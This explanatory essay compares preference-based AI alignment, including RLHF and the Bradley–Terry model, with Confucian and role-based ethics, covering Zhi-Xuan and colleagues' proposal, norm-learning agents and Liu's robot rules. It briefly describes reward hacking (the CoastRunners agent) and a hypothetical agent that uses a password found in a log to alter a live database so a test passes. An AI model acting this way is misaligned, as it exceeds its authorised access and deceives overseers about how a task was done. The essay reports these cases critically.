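# Confucian, relational and harmony-based ethics as targets for AI alignment

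## Preference-based alignment and the Confucian ideas set against it

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave according to a standard that people have reason to endorse, called its alignment target. Chatbot developers base much of this target on the preferences of individual people. They collect many people's choices between pairs of answers and train the system to give the kind of answer people choose. Philosophers and computer scientists, many of them in China or working on Chinese philosophy, have proposed other targets. Some want an AI system to meet the standards of the social role it fills, such as tutor or carer. Some would judge it by the relationship it maintains with a person over months, or by whether it helps people who differ to live and work together. Yi Zeng and colleagues hope that humans and advanced AI will shape their values together, a programme they call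 super co-alignment.

Most of these proposals borrow from Confucianism, the ethical and political tradition that began with the Chinese teacher Confucius (551–479 BCE). Its best-known text, the *Analects*, is a collection of short passages giving the sayings of Confucius and his followers (Eno 2015). It contains few definitions and no system, and readers still argue about how its parts fit together. The people in it are sons, ministers, friends and students, with no obvious counterpart to the anonymous person who chooses between two texts in preference-based alignment.

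That contrast may not matter to engineers, because a proposal can be good philosophy without changing any trained system.

### Aligned with what?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits alignment into a technical problem (how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them) and a normative one (which values to encode). He distinguishes several possible targets for the normative problem. If a student angry about a grade asks a chatbot to make her email to the professor sharper, a system aligned with her instructions does so. One aligned with her intentions works out that she wants the grade reviewed and writes the email to help achieve that. Her revealed preferences are what her behaviour shows she likes, which may be the angriest draft every time. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew all the facts, including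 that this professor writes references. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Alignment with values brings in moral principles, so the email's effect on the professor matters too.

Instructions are the weakest target for alignment. Gabriel illustrates the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. He also cites an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly collecting points, never finishing the race.

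A Confucian reader of the student's email would start instead with what the student owes her teacher, what the teacher owes her, and what a good writing assistant does for someone in her position. Little of the research Gabriel surveys starts there. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator. Confucians are not the only ones who find this too narrow. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, treat alignment as a relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They also report that current practice relies heavily on preferences, even though preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by the circumstances a person has got used to). Dissatisfaction with preferences is therefore not specific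 to Confucian ethics.

Gabriel also doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward, so it suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It suits rights badly, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. The same worry applies to the Confucian duties of a role, and probably to harmony. If Gabriel is correct, a Confucian target might need a different training method as well as new values.

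### How RLHF turns choices into a score

The standard method for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers take a language model that merely continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it follows instructions.
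2. They collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. From many such marks the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number.
3. They let the first model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the score only stands in for what people want, a model that chases it too hard starts to go wrong, so developers also restrain how far the model can drift from where it began.

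The second step needs a link between numbers and choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1/(1+e^-(rA-rB))

If the rewards are equal, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. If A's reward is 1.1 higher, e^-1.1 is about 0.33, so P is 1/1.33, or about 75%. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference affects P, so rewards of 1.1 and 0 give the same P as rewards of 101.1 and 100, and a reward has no meaning as an absolute grade.

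In training, developers work backwards from people's choices to the rewards, adjusting the reward model until it gives those choices high probability. (For each comparison they minimise -log P, where P is the model's probability for the winning answer.) Suppose a hundred annotators compare two versions of the student's email, and 75 pick the angry one. The best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, again about 1.1. But each annotator might have had a 75% chance of picking the angry version, or 75 might have been certain of it and 25 certain of the other. An ordinary reward model fits the same number in both cases, so its rewards don't show whether the annotators disagreed.

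Other information is lost earlier, when the annotator marks her choice. Some early projects let annotators rate the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert explains that the developers then reduced the ratings to a binary signal. Meta's Llama 2 team put a margin for preference strength back into the formula, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements. The preferred answer may also be wrong, since it only has to beat the alternative. In a long conversation, annotators normally judge only the final reply. The reasons for their choices usually aren't recorded.

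For the student's email, the missing information is mostly about relationships. The professor has no say. The annotator has never met the student or the professor, and does not know whether the student will be in the professor's class next term. Gabriel and colleagues add that annotators' preferences can end up determining how a model treats people quite unlike the annotators.

A good reply to these criticisms is that the formula allows an annotator to prefer the politer email because it respects the professor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, explains that the reward represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator used to judge it, and that the labels may come from experts or other AI systems as well as ordinary raters. A developer could hire raters who know the *Analects* well and train the model in the usual way. So a critic who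 claims that RLHF leaves relationships out has to show either that the raters ignored them, which would call for different data, or that one number per answer cannot represent them, which would call for a different objective.

RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use after a model's initial training on internet text. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning and a newer method that rewards answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. Preference-based alignment is an important part of this later training, and the part most concerned with manner and tone.

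### The Confucian vocabulary

Five terms turn up again and again in the proposals. Every English translation of them is contestable, and the glosses below are starting points.

*Ren* (仁) is humaneness, or care for others. It is the central Confucian virtue, mentioned over a hundred times in the *Analects* (Connolly, *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics*). When a student asks what *ren* is, Confucius answers that it is to love people (book 12, passage 22). A colleague shows *ren* if she visits you in hospital, planning to stay an hour, but leaves after ten minutes because she notices that you are tired.

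*Li* (礼) is ritual propriety, from state ceremonies and funerals to everyday courtesy. Confucius tells one student that to restrain oneself and return to *li* is *ren* (*Analects* 12.1), which ties outward form closely to inner virtue. Forty guests at a funeral may offer the widow the same set phrase, and she does not think them insincere. The phrase works because everyone knows it. But Confucius also asks what someone who lacks *ren* could have to do with *li* (3.3), which raises a doubt about condolences from a chatbot that may lack *ren*.

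*He* (和), or harmony, is a working relation among things that remain different. Its opposite is *tong* (同), or sameness. In *Analects* 13.23, the exemplary person seeks harmony and does not simply agree, while the petty person does the reverse. For example, three siblings arranging care for their mother disagree about whether she should move. One has money, one lives nearby, and one has medical training. An arrangement that uses what each can give and leaves room for them to keep arguing is *he*. If the younger two just repeat whatever the eldest thinks, that is *tong*.

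*Zhong* (忠) is commonly translated as loyalty, which here means loyalty to one's role. In *Analects* 3.19, Confucius says that a ruler should treat ministers according to *li*, and ministers should serve the ruler with *zhong*. Winnie Sung warns that "loyalty" suggests blind submission and favouritism, which obscures why Confucius valued *zhong*. Connolly prefers "dutifulness". An accountant shows *zhong* by telling her employer that the books do not balance rather than hiding it to please him.

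Preferences have a place in Confucian ethics through *shu* (恕), or reciprocity. When asked for one word to guide a whole life, Confucius offers *shu* and explains it, in the wording of 5000yan's *The Confucian Concept of Shu (Reciprocity/Empathy)*, as "What you do not wish for yourself, do not impose on others" (15.24). A person practicing *shu* uses their own wishes as starting evidence about other people's. For example, a manager who hates phone calls on Sunday does not make them. But the person still has to check their own wishes against the other party's situation, since some employees would much rather hear on Sunday than on Monday morning.

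*Zhong* and *shu* correct each other. An examiner with only *shu* might pass everybody, since he would not like to fail. An examiner with only *zhong* might refuse a second sitting to a candidate who fainted. In *Analects* 4.15, the disciple Zengzi says that the two together are the "one thread" running through the teaching of Confucius (Kongzi), and that there is nothing more to it. Van Norden (2002), in *The Dao of Kongzi*, argues against making 4.15 the key to the book, because he thinks the passage is unrepresentative and that someone inserted it later. *Zhong* and *shu* are useful ideas either way, but a designer who calls them the essence of Confucianism in order to use them as a ready-made specification for a machine is taking a side in this dispute.

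### Virtue ethics or role ethics?

Scholars also dispute what kind of theory these terms belong to. Some read Confucianism as a virtue ethics like Aristotle's, concerned mainly with good character. On this reading, a person with *ren* has it in every role, whether as a ruler, a teacher or a friend, and roles matter because people develop character by living them. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont instead defend what they call Confucian role ethics, in which roles come first and supply the standards, and what *ren* requires may vary a good deal from one role to another. Rosemont goes further and holds that once we have listed all of someone's roles and relationships, no separate self is left to have a character.

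Both camps cite filial piety, or *xiao* (孝), the devotion of children to parents. The virtue camp sees it as an admirable trait that a child learns at home and later extends to teachers, elders and others, while Rosemont takes it as proof that morality begins in a role, that of son or daughter. Both also have to account for *Analects* 12.11, where Confucius describes good government by saying, "Let the lord be a true lord, the ministers true ministers", and so on through fathers and sons. Sim (2023) shows that the dispute depends heavily on how virtue ethics is defined. Many interpreters agree that Confucius had a virtue ethics if the term means any ethics centred on the agent's character and motives, but the sceptics apply a stricter test. A few scholars fit neither camp, including Lee Ming-huei, who reads Confucian ethics as a theory of duty closer to Kant's.

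The virtue reading suggests that an AI developer should give a model one stable character and expect it to act well in different jobs, such as tutor or carer, while the role reading suggests writing separate norms for each job. A tutor should often withhold the answer, for example, but a reference librarian should provide it. A virtue ethicist can also explain this difference by saying that the same care takes different forms, and in many cases the two designs would lead to the same behavior. They would differ when a developer gives a system a role for which nobody has written norms.

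They also differ when the norms are bad. *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a post on the Chinese-philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, objects that if role ethics only asks a person to be like others in the same role, it has no means of criticising how people generally fill that role. By that standard, a debt-collection bot that bullies people as effectively as the average debt collector would be acceptable. Passage 12.11 of the *Analects* may contain an answer, since a "true" lord is a standard that actual lords can miss, but then someone has to determine what a true debt collector is. The history of Confucianism gives reason for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that reformers and many Communists in twentieth-century China rejected Confucius because they saw in his traditional hierarchies the inequalities they were trying to abolish.

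### The test of influence

A proposal that invokes these ideas may have shaped a working system, or it may have supplied an opening paragraph. Four questions help to tell the cases apart, and the name for them in the sections that follow is the test of influence:

(a) Does the work cite the tradition?

(b) Did the tradition choose the problem or the scenario?

(c) Did it change the objective, the representation, the data or the evaluation?

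(d) Did a comparison show a gain over a version without it?

A yes to (a) is weak evidence by itself, because an author can easily add a citation of the *Analects* after finishing the design. More important, other traditions recommend many of the same designs. Seok (2024) illustrates this in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, although that is not his purpose. He argues for AI that learns role-specific duties instead of following general rules from the top down. He supports this partly by quoting the robot ethicist Keith Abney, who recommends virtue ethics for robots partly because it stresses excellent performance in a particular role. Abney makes no appeal to Confucius in that passage. An engineer who built a role-specific carebot could have got the idea from Seok, Abney or a nursing manual.

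Seok's essay is also a convenient first case for the other questions. The answer to (a) is yes, because he cites the tradition at length and takes seriously a passage that seems to count against him, *Analects* 2.12, where Confucius denies that the exemplary person is a vessel, or mere tool. The answer to (b) is partly yes, because the Confucian concern with personal relationships leads him to chatbots and assistive robots as the natural place to begin. For (c) and (d) it is no, because although he thinks a system could be trained to recognise role-specific duties, he builds no system, collects no data and runs no experiment. That is no failing in a philosophical essay, but it means the essay is not evidence that Confucian ideas improve AI.

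Question (c) can separate cases that look similar. A team might choose to study care for ageing parents because of filial piety, then collect pairwise preferences from crowdworkers and train on them in the usual way. Confucian ethics would then have influenced the topic but not the method. If the team had raters judge whether an answer suited the relationship between the parties, Confucian ethics would also have influenced the data.

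Question (d) is the hardest to answer well. Adding a paragraph of Confucian guidance to a model's instructions may improve its answers only because any thoughtful paragraph would. A fair comparison therefore needs a second version with equally careful guidance, either from another source or in plain words that don't draw on any tradition. The measure of success must also be fair to both versions. A questionnaire on Confucian virtues would favor the model with Confucian instructions, because those instructions already contain something close to the correct answers.

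## The argument for aligning AI with social roles

The fullest case for role-based standards comes from outside Confucian philosophy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should follow the standards of the social role it fills, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They reach this by rejecting four assumptions, which they call "preferentist":

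1. People behave, roughly, as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility (the value it puts on each possible outcome, weighted by how likely the outcome is), and designers should build and analyse AI on that model.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

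Few researchers would sign all four, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment, RLHF included, rely on at least two.

### Do choices show what people value?

To learn preferences from choices, a developer needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality. The probability that someone picks option c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the option's expected utility for her and β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula of RLHF. Raising β to 3 turns a 75% chance of picking the angry draft of the student's email into 96%, and with β at 0 she might as well toss a coin.

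The model allows for mistakes but treats them all as random noise. Real people err in regular ways, for example by weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Developers could try to learn these biases along with the preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that makes this difficult. The same behaviour could come from someone who pursues her goals imperfectly or from someone with the opposite goals who systematically acts against them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices made after long thought.

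A second difficulty is that people cannot always compare their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra hundred euros a month abroad would make her prefer to emigrate, but it may not. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger. RLHF has the same problem. Annotators who cannot compare two answers but have to choose may pick at random. The reward model then learns equal rewards for both, so a trivial improvement to either answer gives it the higher reward.

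Such cases are not unusual. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference omits the reasons behind it. Words such as "honest" or "cruel" both describe an action and judge it, and people build their preferences out of judgments like these. They therefore propose that an AI system model a person as evaluating the options under several such concepts, trading those evaluations off where possible, and then acting.

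A defender of preferences can accept most of this and keep the utility function as an approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a utility function over whole histories can capture values that a simple reward cannot, such as keeping a promise, and that richer models are harder to compute with. They also accept a single reward for buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, where people willingly trade off their values. Their objection applies to choices like emigration, which a system that helps with anything will eventually have to help with.

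### Does a rational agent have to maximise?

Even if people don't maximise expected utility, perhaps a sufficiently intelligent machine must. The usual argument is that an agent with any other preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent owns A and prefers it to A-minus, which is A with a coin missing, but cannot compare either with B. A trader offers B for A, and the agent agrees because it has no reason to refuse. He then offers A-minus for B, and it agrees again, so it has lost a coin and gained nothing.

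Gustafsson uses this type of argument to show that rational preferences must rank all options. Thornley replies that the agent only needs to refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up A it rejects A-minus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Thornley. They add that maximising most utility functions exactly takes more computation than any agent could perform, and that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

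This matters when one agent fills several roles. Suppose designers give an assistant one reward for tutoring and another for booking travel, and it maximises the total over time. If bookings earn reward more reliably, it has an incentive to steer a pupil away from lessons and towards booking a trip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks ways of tutoring and ranks ways of booking, but does not rank a day spent on one against a day spent on the other. Such an agent would work hard at whichever job it has and have no reason to switch.

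They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale, and that a maximiser might be made safe in other ways, for instance by keeping it uncertain about its goal. Competition between developers might also favour maximisers even if rationality does not require them. The argument therefore answers the objection that role-bound agents would be irrational, but it does not show that anyone can build one.

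### What a good assistant owes one person

When people's preferences change because they learn something, a designer can handle this by aiming at their informed preferences. But people also drift, deliberately take up new ways of life, or adapt to bad circumstances, and then neither their earlier nor their later preferences are better informed. A system that optimises for a person's current preferences may shift them to make them easier to satisfy. Preferences also depend on other people, as when a parent wants a child to be well.

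Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system serving one person should be aligned with the criteria for its task, and that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would help the emigrant see what each choice involves, without claiming to know which country she should choose. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on her behalf.

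They think developers already do something like this under another name. An annotator who answers "How well do these responses follow the provided instructions?" is judging how good an answer is of its kind, whether or not she wants it herself. On this reading, RLHF teaches a model the standards of assistance, and preferences are only the data it learns them from. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that the standards are fixed when the data is collected, while users and the world keep changing. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that standard reinforcement learning does not train on principled normative criteria at all.

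Each is right about a different stage of the process. The annotator applies a criterion, but the model receives only her choice. A role standard can therefore shape RLHF through the instructions to annotators. But a developer who wants a model to apply that standard to unfamiliar cases has to hope that the reward model infers it from many such choices.

Defenders of preference-based alignment can reasonably reply that people want their assistants to keep to a role, much as they want a doctor who sometimes refuses them antibiotics, so the role standard is itself a preference. But the two standards sometimes lead to different behavior. Suppose a man asks his assistant for flattery every morning, understands what it does to his judgment, and still wants it after a year's reflection. An assistant aligned with his informed preferences would flatter him. One aligned with the ideal of good assistance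 probably would not, or would do so less, and someone would have to justify overruling him.

### Who sets the standard

The usual justification for adding up preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person maximises expected utility, if they share the same beliefs, and if the AI system must also maximise expected utility and prefer whatever everyone prefers, then its utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

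U = w1U1 + w2U2 + ... + wnUn

The weights are fixed in advance. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person she would turn out to be should assume she was equally likely to be any of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premises, for the reasons above, and also dispute that adding up preferences would capture the right things. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but adding up their answers leaves out the novelists' interests. If most annotators do not notice a certain kind of slur, a model trained on their pooled judgments will learn to use it. An AI planner that optimised for everyone's preferences would also face an intractable calculation, and no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one.

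They propose instead that the people affected negotiate norms for each kind of system. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and assistants would avoid harmful language. The approach is contractualist, meaning that a standard has authority because it comes from a fair agreement or because nobody could reasonably reject it. People who rank outcomes very differently may still agree on rules, and rules are easier to learn than a billion sets of preferences.

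Negotiation may fail, though, or never take place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can often use the agreement people would have reached, and that disagreement does little damage where a system affects only its own user. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) goes further and recommends that systems approximate the ideal agreement with less demanding methods when time or computing power runs short. But a hypothetical agreement has no parties who can object when a designer guesses it wrongly, so power shifts back to the designer. Li warns that real negotiation also has drawbacks, because it puts the work on the affected groups and its results depend on whether a community has the institutions to carry it out.

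### How much of this is Confucian?

*Beyond Preferences* contains no Confucian source in its text or references. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's work on language models when discussing standards suited to a system's social role. They take from the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson the idea that a person has different goals and obligations as a parent and as a worker, and they draw their account of fair agreement from Rawls, Scanlon and Gauthier.

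The omission is interesting because Zhi-Xuan knew the Confucian argument well. In a 2020 talk, while a doctoral student at MIT, Zhi-Xuan argued that alignment researchers drew on only a small part of philosophy. They treated people as driven by reward, rationality as maximising expected value, and ethics as a matter of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan said that other traditions might offer ideas these researchers were missing, and that drawing on them would also be a fairer way to decide what AI should do in a world where people disagree.

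The main Confucian example was *li*, ritual propriety. Game theorists tend to explain norms as products of individual preferences, as when people settle on a side of the road because they want to avoid collisions. On one reading of Confucius, many norms come before preferences. The philosopher Kwong-loi Shun argues that without shared forms such as a bow or a period of mourning, people could not express respect or even make it intelligible. If so, what someone values depends partly on the norms she grew up with, and an AI system should not begin by learning each person's values separately and then balancing them. Zhi-Xuan had grown up finding much of Confucian thought pointless and oppressive, and reconsidered partly after finding a similar idea in Anderson's work. The paper, which came four years later, refers to Anderson but not to Confucius.

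Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered the talk by arguing that the purpose of alignment is to find a general method for building systems that pursue a specific task, interpreted as people meant it. Markets, governments and public pressure would then determine how people use such systems, as they do with other technologies. He argued that a designer who tries to define "the good" and then optimises it hard has to get the definition almost exactly right, whereas one who builds a system with common sense and optimises less hard can make some errors. He therefore thought philosophical variety mattered less than Zhi-Xuan supposed.

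Zhi-Xuan replied that common sense includes social and moral sense, so it may be nearly as hard to define as the good, and that personal assistants and care robots need a lot of it. Shah pointed out that children acquire common sense without any theory of ethics. The 2024 proposal is closer to Shah's position than the talk was. A standard for tutors does not define the good, and a parent who says "teach my son fractions" already means that the tutor shouldn't do his homework for him. The remaining dispute is whether a system can learn such standards well enough from ordinary training, which is partly an experimental question.

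Ames and Rosemont, who defend Confucian role ethics, would object instead to how Zhi-Xuan and colleagues understand a role. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a role is close to a function, and a self-driving car can have one. For Ames and Rosemont, a role is a relationship between particular people, as when a woman is one man's daughter and one boy's teacher. Rosemont holds that there is no self separate from these roles, and he insists that people live them rather than merely play them. Ames prefers the term "human becomings" because these relationships keep forming people throughout their lives. A daughter learns her obligations by growing up as a daughter and following the example of others, without ever having agreed to them.

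Rosemont's case against individualism is aimed at the contractualist starting point of separate persons who could accept or reject a bargain. To write a standard for an AI tutor, a contractualist would convene pupils, parents and schools, while a follower of Ames and Rosemont would study admired teachers with their pupils. The contractualist's standard would apply to tutors in general, but Ames and Rosemont would expect theirs to change as a tutor and a child got to know each other. They would also have to explain how a machine that does not live its role in their sense could have a role at all.

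### Four hard cases

Li observes that nurses may be trained to focus on holistic care and advocacy for the patient, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment, although both professions accept the same broad principles of medical ethics. An AI assistant on a hospital ward might serve both. Suppose a patient tells it he has stopped taking a drug that makes him sick and asks it not to tell the doctor. An advocate would keep his confidence and press for a different drug, while an aid to diagnosis would tell the doctor. Contractualism offers an attractive answer, because patients, nurses and doctors could all accept a rule that the assistant explains at the outset which information it passes on, and then helps the patient make his complaint. The rule works because the parties share a purpose. If the assistant also reported to an insurer, a fair agreement would be much harder to find.

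Role ethics has trouble criticising a role that everyone fills badly. Negotiation helps by including people whom the role's usual occupants ignore, such as the tenants when a landlord uses a screening assistant. But people can agree to something unjust. Suppose a family sets up a household assistant, and everyone, including the daughter, agrees that she should give up her studies to look after her grandparents. *Position* (2026), which argues for a minimum moral standard that no preference can override, objects that negotiating with people who hold harmful values may end in endorsing those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking for standards that no one could reasonably reject. But the daughter agreed to the arrangement, so to show that she could reasonably have rejected it, a designer needs an account of what she is owed that does not depend on what she agreed to.

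**An assistant with no settled role.** A sixteen-year-old asks a general-purpose assistant to write his history essay. A tutor should refuse and a ghostwriter should comply, and the assistant may be either. He may then ask it about a quarrel with his father. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for modes that the user selects or that the developer sets in the model's instructions, but a boy in distress is unlikely to change modes first. The ideal of a good assistant offers some guidance, since it includes respect for his deeper values, and he may value learning history. But that ideal is much less detailed than the standards of teaching, which teachers have debated for centuries. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds a related weakness in research on socially desirable AI behaviour, where researchers often leave the normative concept unspecified and do not define the population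 it should represent.

Role standards are clearest when an agent exceeds its authorised scope. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing software test. The agent finds a password in a log file and uses it to alter the live customer database, and the test passes. The manager may be pleased until she learns how it was done. If the agent aims to satisfy her preferences, whether it avoids such an act depends on how well it predicts her reaction. Under a role standard, the act is wrong whatever her reaction, just as it is wrong for a plumber with a key to the kitchen to go through the bedroom drawers. But a clear standard is of little use by itself, because the agent has to recognise the limit and care about it. The proposal to build agents with no preference between contexts would remove one motive for exceeding the limit, but an agent could still do so to finish its task.

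### Roles in published specifications

Some developers already describe their assistants by role. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, suggested in May 2024 thinking of the assistant as a talented, high-integrity employee. The manager is the user or, when another company builds a product on the model, that company. The comparison helps explain whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

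In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic uses as a guide what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, adjusted for the ways in which Claude differs from a human professional. It acknowledges that the comparison is limited because Claude is not paid and cannot quit as a person can. Anthropic therefore uses the analogy to invoke a standard of conduct without basing that standard on a contract or wages. This is closer to Ames and Rosemont's view than to a bargain, but neither company gives a Confucian reason for it, and both rely on the ordinary idea of a good employee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard the written principles that developers use in training as steps towards their own proposal, even though the developers largely chose those principles without negotiating them with the people affected.

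### Agents that learn norms by watching

Written specifications cannot cover the unwritten rules of a particular ward or office. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that work out such rules by observation. The agents live in a small grid world and eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Each agent's appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some duties belong to only one role. A cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted has to clean it within 20 steps, and a farmer has to pay the cleaner in apples.

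A newcomer assumes that everyone else follows the same norms while also pursuing their own interests. If another agent walks past ripe apples on someone's land, that is surprising unless a norm forbids taking them. Suppose the newcomer gives such a norm a 5% chance, and the behaviour is four times as likely if the norm exists. One sighting raises the chance to about 17%, a second to 46%, and a fifth to 98%. The newcomer then subtracts a penalty from its reward for breaking any norm it believes in. It performs duties in the order they arise, so it cannot weigh one against another, as the ward assistant needed to do.

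In the main experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. It had 68 possible norms to consider, of which the others followed five. On average over 13 runs, it came to believe in 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. Some errors came from coincidence. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move when dirt exceeded 55%, and concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Its confidence that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner reached only 0.4, apparently because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. A human apprentice would see that the farmer was trying to pay, but the newcomer apparently took the failures as evidence that no duty existed.

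When the experienced agents followed all five norms, the group collected more reward and kept more of its apple fields alive than when they followed none. Passing the norms on was harder. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran six agents, two to a role, which died and were replaced by new agents that did not know the norms. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but role duties did not survive reliably when they lived 600. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents that were unsure of the norms often abandoned a duty halfway through. Three agents that started with no norms could also converge on shared ones, but many of these were useless.

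Language models start with far more social knowledge, so *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on norms they could not have read about. A model enters a simulated café, shop or post office with other agents and one of 50 hidden, arbitrary rules, such as a particular queue shape. The simulation lets it break the rule, but a red X then appears on the offender for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the model has to complete new errands using what it learned, and an errand counts as a success only if the model finishes it without a single violation.

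The best model succeeded 55.3% of the time. The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations but learned little from watching others, and further training improved this only slightly. These results bear on Shah's point about children, since models may absorb a great deal of common sense from text and still fail to pick up local customs, as a care robot would need to. However, the test measures only part of what Confucians mean by *li*. Its rules are deliberately meaningless, so learning one, such as queuing in a zigzag, does not teach a model to show respect.

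*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a simpler way to keep norms separate from preferences, which is to let people state both. Its agent, SocialBot, answers questions in a workplace chat program. A user can tell it that she likes AI, and separately that it must share her likes about AI when others ask. The first statement is a fact about her, and the second is a rule about what the agent should do with that fact. An ordinary reward model would have to combine both into one score.

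### Applying the test of influence

In a 2020 talk, Zhi-Xuan cited the tradition and used it to choose a problem, how AI should learn norms that shape people's values, so the answers to (a) and (b) are yes. The talk included no system, data or experiment, so the answers to (c) and (d) are no.

For *Beyond Preferences*, the answer to (a) is no, and so, as far as its text shows, are the answers to the rest. The paper credits Anderson with the idea that norms come before preferences, though the talk's Confucian idea may also have shaped the author's thinking on this point.

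Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did change a representation, since their agents hold explicit beliefs about shared norms and the duties of particular roles. They explain this using game theory, law-like rules and cognitive science. They mention that an agent might learn rituals better as habits or skills through practice, but they choose to work with abstract rules, which leaves out the form of norm closest to *li*. Their comparison for (d), five norms against none, shows a benefit from having norms, which would equally support any tradition with a rule about cleaning the river. *NormGym* takes its account of norms from Hadfield and Weingast's work on how communities classify and punish misconduct, and its arbitrary rules from research on "silly rules".

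## Confucian role ethics in robots: rules, software and experiments

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued for role-based standards without citing Confucius. Liu (2023), in *Confucian robotic ethics*, starts from the *Analects* and ends with seven rules for robots. She is a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, and has in mind future robots that will face moral decisions their programmers did not foresee. She admits that Confucian ethics is about forming character rather than following rules, so she has to read the *Analects* liberally to get rules out of it. Slightly shortened, they are:

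- CR1, from *zhong* (loyalty to one's role): a robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role.
- CR2, from *shu* (reciprocity): it should not impose on people what they dislike most or prefer least, when it has other options.
- CR3, from trustworthiness: it must speak and act in a trustworthy way.
- CR4, from righteousness: it must assess each situation flexibly and make the most appropriate decision.
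- CR5, from humility: it must be humble in speech and manner.
- CR6, from respectfulness: it must respect its task and the person it is talking to.
- CR7, from *ren* (humaneness): it must help people who are trying to improve morally, unless this would break CR1 or CR2, and it must refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them.

Liu puts the role first because she thinks machines with great powers should have narrow jobs. A health-care robot, for example, should look after its patient without judging whether his life is worth prolonging, and it should not help him end it if he asks. She cites *Analects* 8.14, where Confucius advises against meddling in the business of an office one doesn't hold.

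Liu contrasts CR3 with a Kantian rule that a robot must never lie. If a violent man asks a household robot where his wife is hiding, the Kantian rule requires the robot to tell him. Under CR3 it should do what a trustworthy person would do, and most trustworthy people would mislead him. To know this, the robot would need a databank of how virtuous people have behaved in many situations, which Liu concedes would be daunting to build. CR4 needs something similar, because the rule doesn't help a robot work out which decision is most appropriate, and a robot that could already do so would hardly need it.

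She leaves out filial piety, although it is central to Confucian family ethics. She argues that it belongs to human families, and that a robot with a special devotion to its designer or adoptive "parent" could be very dangerous to everyone else.

### The trolley and the footbridge

Liu tests her rules on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the lever case, a robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the robot can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the man.

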